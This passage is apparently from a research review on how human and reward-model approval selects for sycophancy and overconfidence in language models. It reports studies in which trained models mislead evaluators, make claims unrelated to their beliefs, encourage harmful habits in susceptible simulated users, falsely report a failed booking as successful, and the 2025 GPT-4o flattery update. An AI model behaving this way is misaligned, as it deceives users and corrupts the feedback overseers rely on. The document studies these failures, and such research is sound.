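None of these datasets isolates praise. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer by using a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. In their example, a plain answer about the health benefits of exercise becomes one that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs.

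They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would have if praise made no difference. This leaves little extra approval for either false belief or pleasure to explain. The result also fits the research on human flattery, since these judges were bystanders reading praise meant for someone else. However, the rewriting wasn't perfect. In the exercise example, it added praise but dropped the plain answer's mention of research.

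The sample is also too small to rule out a modest preference. With 100 pairs, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. A true 55–45 preference for flattery would easily go unnoticed, but it is enough to make flattery much more common under a weak KL penalty.

Language model judges behaved quite differently from people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. If judges with this bias replace human raters, they could select flattery that no person was misled by or even liked.

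Four reward models trained largely on public preference data chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or less often, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match how often people choose flattery overall and still reward it in cases where most people would not.

People may respond more warmly to praise when it is directed at them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their evaluations of the computer, even when they recognised the flattery as insincere or inaccurate. These experiments are the best evidence that praise can win approval without being believed, but they tested people who were flattered directly, so they apply more to users than to contractors.

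### Users who hear that they were right

More is at stake when a model tells people they behaved well than when it compliments their questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). They also examined 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had ruled against all of these writers, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

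Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, those who read affirming replies rated themselves 2.0 and 1.5 points more in the right in the imagined conflicts, and 1.0 point more in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whom the AI had criticised.

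In the imagined conflicts, the affirming reply was wrong if we accept the forum's verdict, so better content is unlikely to explain its higher ratings. Style is unlikely to explain them either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint of the same title that GPT-4o wrote both replies in the same style, with opposite verdicts. One experiment also varied the tone separately, and a warm, human-like tone had no reliable effect on ratings of quality or on how far participants felt they were in the right.

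So participants either believed the affirming reply or enjoyed it, and probably many did both. They clearly came to think better of their conduct, which ratings alone couldn't have shown, but we can't tell from the study's design how much of the extra approval came from that belief. Their comments suggest that belief played a part. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the critical AI. People who knew they were enjoying flattery would be unlikely to describe the AI that way. Many had a false impression of the AI, whatever they believed about the conflict.

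The live chats are harder to interpret because the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the affirming chatbot gave them the better answer.

All three experiments also lacked a neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement, so it is unclear whether affirmation raised their approval of the replies or condemnation lowered it. Naveed and Fain (2026) partly address this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no such instructions. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

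Participants rated the objective version lowest for both respect and satisfaction. Its average respect score was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

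Extra flattery therefore didn't measurably raise approval, while removing flattery lowered it somewhat. If raters in training react the same way, their approval may do more to preserve a model's existing flattery than to increase it. But the ordinary model may already have been close to the limit, since it validated users in 78% of its replies on the ELEPHANT test.

Naveed and Fain's experiment doesn't separate the reasons for approval. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants couldn't be misled about which answer was correct. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, participants may also have rated the objective version lower because of its manner rather than because it disagreed with them. A cleaner experiment would compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*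 (2026) makes this comparison to study how AI affects people's experience of human company.

### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Unlike a compliment on the question, a confident word like "definitely" can make a wrong answer look right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by telling language models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

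Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

This experiment is clear evidence that confident wording can mislead raters about accuracy, and it comes close to comparing ordinary raters with informed ones. But Hosking and colleagues, who served as the informed raters, only counted errors and didn't report how highly they would have rated each answer. The experiment therefore can't show how much the crowdworkers' mistakes raised the ratings they gave.

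Seeming accurate may not have raised an answer's score much. In a related analysis, factual errors lowered an answer's quality score far less than a refusal to answer did. If raters care little about accuracy, they have little reason to reward an answer for seeming accurate. However, the analysis relied on crowdworkers to find the errors, and they found too few, so it could underestimate how much accuracy matters to raters.

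Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues caution that either could influence the other. When they paired a prompt with an answer written for a different prompt, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the answer, even though its accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt. Raters who dislike an answer apparently become more likely to think it false, and they may likewise find an answer more assertive because they already like it. The models also wrote a new answer for each instruction, so the content varied along with the tone.

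A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues makes it easier to tell misled raters from pleased ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of these misconceptions. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers weren't the user, so the agreement didn't flatter them, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

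Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Pleasure at being agreed with can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are persuasion and better writing. The agreeing replies were unusually polished, because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. But they were selected this way for easy and hard misconceptions alike, so polish alone doesn't explain the trend well. It seems more likely that crowdworkers were persuaded when they knew too little to resist a convincing argument.

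The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The bare correction contained no explanation, so the reward model may only have been scoring fuller answers higher. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

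People trust confident wording in other languages as well as in English, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). But relying on an answer suggests that people believe it, not that they would rate it highly. Connecting belief to ratings would require a comparison with informed raters.

### Confidence with the answer held fixed

Tests of reward models control content better than any of these studies of people, because researchers can score the same answer with and without a sign of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard benchmark and added a high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer.

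When two copies of an answer differed only in this confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When Leng and colleagues gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

Both copies give the same answer, so better content can't explain the preference in any single comparison. But the reward models could have learned the preference because confident answers in the training data were usually better, because confident answers misled raters, or because raters disliked hedges. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

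Fein and colleagues used wording closer to ordinary speech. Their five reward models scored answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A well-designed reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this hedge than without it, but all five scored it lower. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

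The preference for confidence was somewhat selective. Fein and colleagues also labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each reward model favoured higher labels on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was close to zero in the weakest model and 0.35 in the best, where 1 would be perfect.

They then removed the direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. Each reward model still favoured direct wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, but now favoured hedged wording where it had ranked a wrong answer first. The models evidently had some information about when confidence was deserved, but their general bias against hedging had masked it.

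If confidence had earned reward because it marked better answers, removing the bias against hedging should have made the reward models worse at recognising good answers. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of that ability, was 70.1% both before and after the change. The bias therefore contributed little to their accuracy, at least on that test, whereas the preference for agreeing with users was hard to separate from the reward for being right.

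## Experiments and a deployed case in which approval was the training signal

Reward models score the same answer higher when it is worded confidently, but that alone doesn't show how training on those scores changes a language model. In a few experiments, researchers have trained a model on approval, or on an imitation of it, and compared its answers before and after. OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on the public in April 2025.

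Training on approval might only make existing phrases more frequent, so that "definitely" appears in 45% of answers instead of 10%. It might also reshape them for their new use, which Gould and Vrba would call secondary adaptation. Reshaping should cause changes that a rise in frequency alone would not. The trained model might use forms that the starting model never produced, reserve a phrase for people it can mislead, or make mistakes that are harder to spot.

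### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Before this training, the models had learned from examples of arguments and programs.

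Wen and colleagues used rewards that imitated human judges. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study showed that evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs.

They then asked 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the answers. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer.

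| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness as a control, accuracy improved and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less.

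The errors had become harder to spot, apparently because the trained model argued more convincingly. Both reading models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer. The trained model produced plausible statistics and kept arguing for the same side. In the examples that Wen and colleagues print, training improved the argument but left its mild opening, "I think Answer B is right," unchanged.

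The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on a few test inputs instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

Some of this may be ordinary improvement in writing. The starting model for the reading task had only 531 examples from which to learn how to argue, and better writing would make its correct answers more convincing too.

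In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the original training code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they couldn't favour true answers, and the language model could increase its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

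Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Training with a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages may not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would make their poor readability partly a side effect of the limit.

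Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited evaluators' information by design, because real evaluators face the same constraint. The critics objected that the paper never mentions the shortened passages. The critics are right that the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. But it is informative about a narrower case, in which the reward depends on how an answer sounds and cannot depend on whether it is true, as when a model writes "The answer is definitely X" and raters can't check X. Under those conditions, training refined the model's arguments, which misled people who had the passage in front of them.

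### Claims that stopped following the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers tested two Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In the test, a customer in an imaginary shop asks for a product with a certain feature, and the model has product data that the customer can't see. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

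| Product data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Liang and colleagues also estimated what each model believed, using the probability it gave to an answer when they asked about the feature in a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the models had mostly not become confused about the facts, but their claims depended less on what they believed. To measure this, they defined a Bullshit Index:

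BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true (a probability) and its claim (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model gives half of the features a 90% probability and the other half 10%. If it claims 90% of the likely features and 10% of the unlikely ones, r is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If it claims 95% and 80%, r is about 0.23 and the index is 0.77. A consistent liar would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

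In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED display, but the data don't include the panel type for two of the three models on offer. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer that this information was missing. Afterwards, it wrote that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The starting model could surely have produced this ordinary advertising language, but after RLHF the assistant used it to respond to a factual question that it couldn't answer.

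Liang and colleagues also had a language model label answers for paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. After RLHF, paltering was 57.8% more frequent in the shop and also seemed to do more damage. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, it lowered the measured benefit to the customer by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards. The loss from unverified claims hardly changed. The model may have become better at paltering, or it may have paltered more often when the product lacked what the customer wanted, so that similar wording led to worse purchases.

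The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims about features. People who labelled the same answers agreed little more often than chance, scoring 0.03–0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although the language model matched the majority's verdict 70–90% of the time. In 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, paltering rose by only 7.9%. The table depends on the simpler judgement of whether the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

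### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

A model could also learn to mislead only certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and training made the model's answers more like those in the thumbs-up conversations.

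In one setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot therapist. Some of them, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist wants to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model advises her on how to keep anyone from noticing and calls the plan "clever", an ordinary compliment that it has learned to give to someone it may harm.

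This is targeted use, but the model may not have recognised that anyone was gullible. In a further test, the user descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. Reinforcement learning can evidently attach a behaviour to any cue that predicts reward. A behaviour learned this way could still have a function, as the firefly's flash does.

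It's less clear that the function is to mislead. Many of the users whose feedback could be gamed wanted permission, and they may have rewarded the chatbot simply for giving it.

The booking assistant is a clearer case of deception. A user asks it to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In Krstić's terms, the result was a good rating and the function was to mislead, because the user approved only after believing the claim.

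Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer people away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Some steering had also appeared without the filter. The filter removed the tactic that was easiest to detect, and this subtler one took its place. One would expect something similar from an evolutionary arms race, although here the researchers supplied the pressure.

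These results come from simulated users, so they are limited evidence about real ones. Williams and colleagues chose the traits of the gameable users, and their booking tool always failed. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared conversations with human and simulated users, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. People and models encouraged each other's sycophancy, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn. Williams and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but provides little evidence of how often models would manipulate real users.

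### A lower threshold for everyone

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't target particular users because it can't tell them apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Forum users had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

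The starting model told 34% of the at-fault writers, and 61% of the others, that they were not in the wrong. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the figure for at-fault writers by 3–4 points. With no validation-seekers in training, that figure stayed at 34–36%. Explicitly asking for honesty barely reduced the rise in endorsement, which was 11 points for at-fault writers who asked and 13 points for those who did not.

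Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to separate two possible causes, a weaker ability to tell who was at fault and a greater readiness to endorse anyone. Let H be the share of not-at-fault writers whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault writers. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F),

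threshold c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

For the starting model, d′ is 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69 and c is about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. These changes imply that the model endorsed about half of the at-fault writers and 79% of the others. It distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, but endorsed both more often.

In this case, flattery became more common but changed very little. But when the model was given each user's goal during training, it endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault users with other goals less often than the starting model did. The same kind of reward can therefore make flattery more common everywhere or concentrate it on certain people, depending on the information the model has about them. Williams and colleagues note that a model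 usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. Ordinary RLHF should therefore be closer to the case in which users' goals are hidden.

The same formulas can be applied to Liang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, comparing products that had the feature with products that lacked it. RLHF lowered the threshold from about 0 to −1.2, so much of the change was a greater readiness to say yes. But d′ also fell, from 2.3 to 1.5, which a lower threshold alone would not cause. This means the model's claims also distinguished less well between products with and without the feature.

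Common benchmarks did not detect most of these changes. Sycophancy scores barely moved in Williams and colleagues' main experiments or in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, probably because the benchmarks used different questions from those on which behaviour had changed. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their base models to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, but they also differed from their base models in other ways.

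Research on models' internal mechanisms also suggests that post-training can change how often models are sycophantic while leaving the underlying mechanism largely intact. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares models that share pretraining but differ in post-training. Llama-3.3-70B was about a tenth as sycophantic as Llama-3.1-70B, yet the overlap between the components involved in sycophancy and those involved in lying barely changed. In another pair, preference training made a Mistral model 3.6 times as sycophantic, and the overlap again stayed almost the same. These comparisons don't isolate approval as the cause of the changes in sycophancy, and a stable mechanism could still produce new wording or act in new contexts.

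### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

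OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had pushed the model towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

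Changing the weights of two rewards can have this effect even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a flattering opening loses 0.5 points on the main reward but gains 1 point on the thumbs-up reward. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.35 points overall. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.1. With a β of 0.1 and a starting share of 10%, flattery would appear in 0.3% of answers at the ideal RLHF optimum in the first case and 23% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

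OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no test for it in its release process. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the model.

Approval therefore influenced the result twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release the model. A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because they measured much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. If users liked flattery, a more flattering model would look like an improvement.

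By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In later tests reported in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and challenged users more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

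The available evidence suggests that the update made flattery more frequent rather than more refined. Users noticed the praise within days, so it had not become much harder to spot. New instructions also seem to have reduced it without retraining, which suggests that the model could already answer in a less flattering way. But the updated model may have encouraged anger or impulsive acts in conversations where earlier versions would have been more careful. Researchers would need both versions' answers to the same prompts to find out, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

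The update also can't establish how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up data, because OpenAI introduced the changes together and removed them together in the rollback. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train further versions, each without one of the changes. The company offered only an early assessment that each change may have contributed.

Even if the thumbs-up reward caused most of the problem, users may have approved because they believed the praise, because they enjoyed it, or for reasons unrelated to it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of another widely used chatbot, reports that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learned to favour flattery. In Sober's terms, this would be selection of flattery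 without selection for it by users, though the reward model would then reward the phrases themselves. The chatbot's developers did not use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward and kept it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. If ChatGPT's feedback had the same bias, some of GPT-4o's flattery could have spread without misleading or even pleasing the people who pressed the button.
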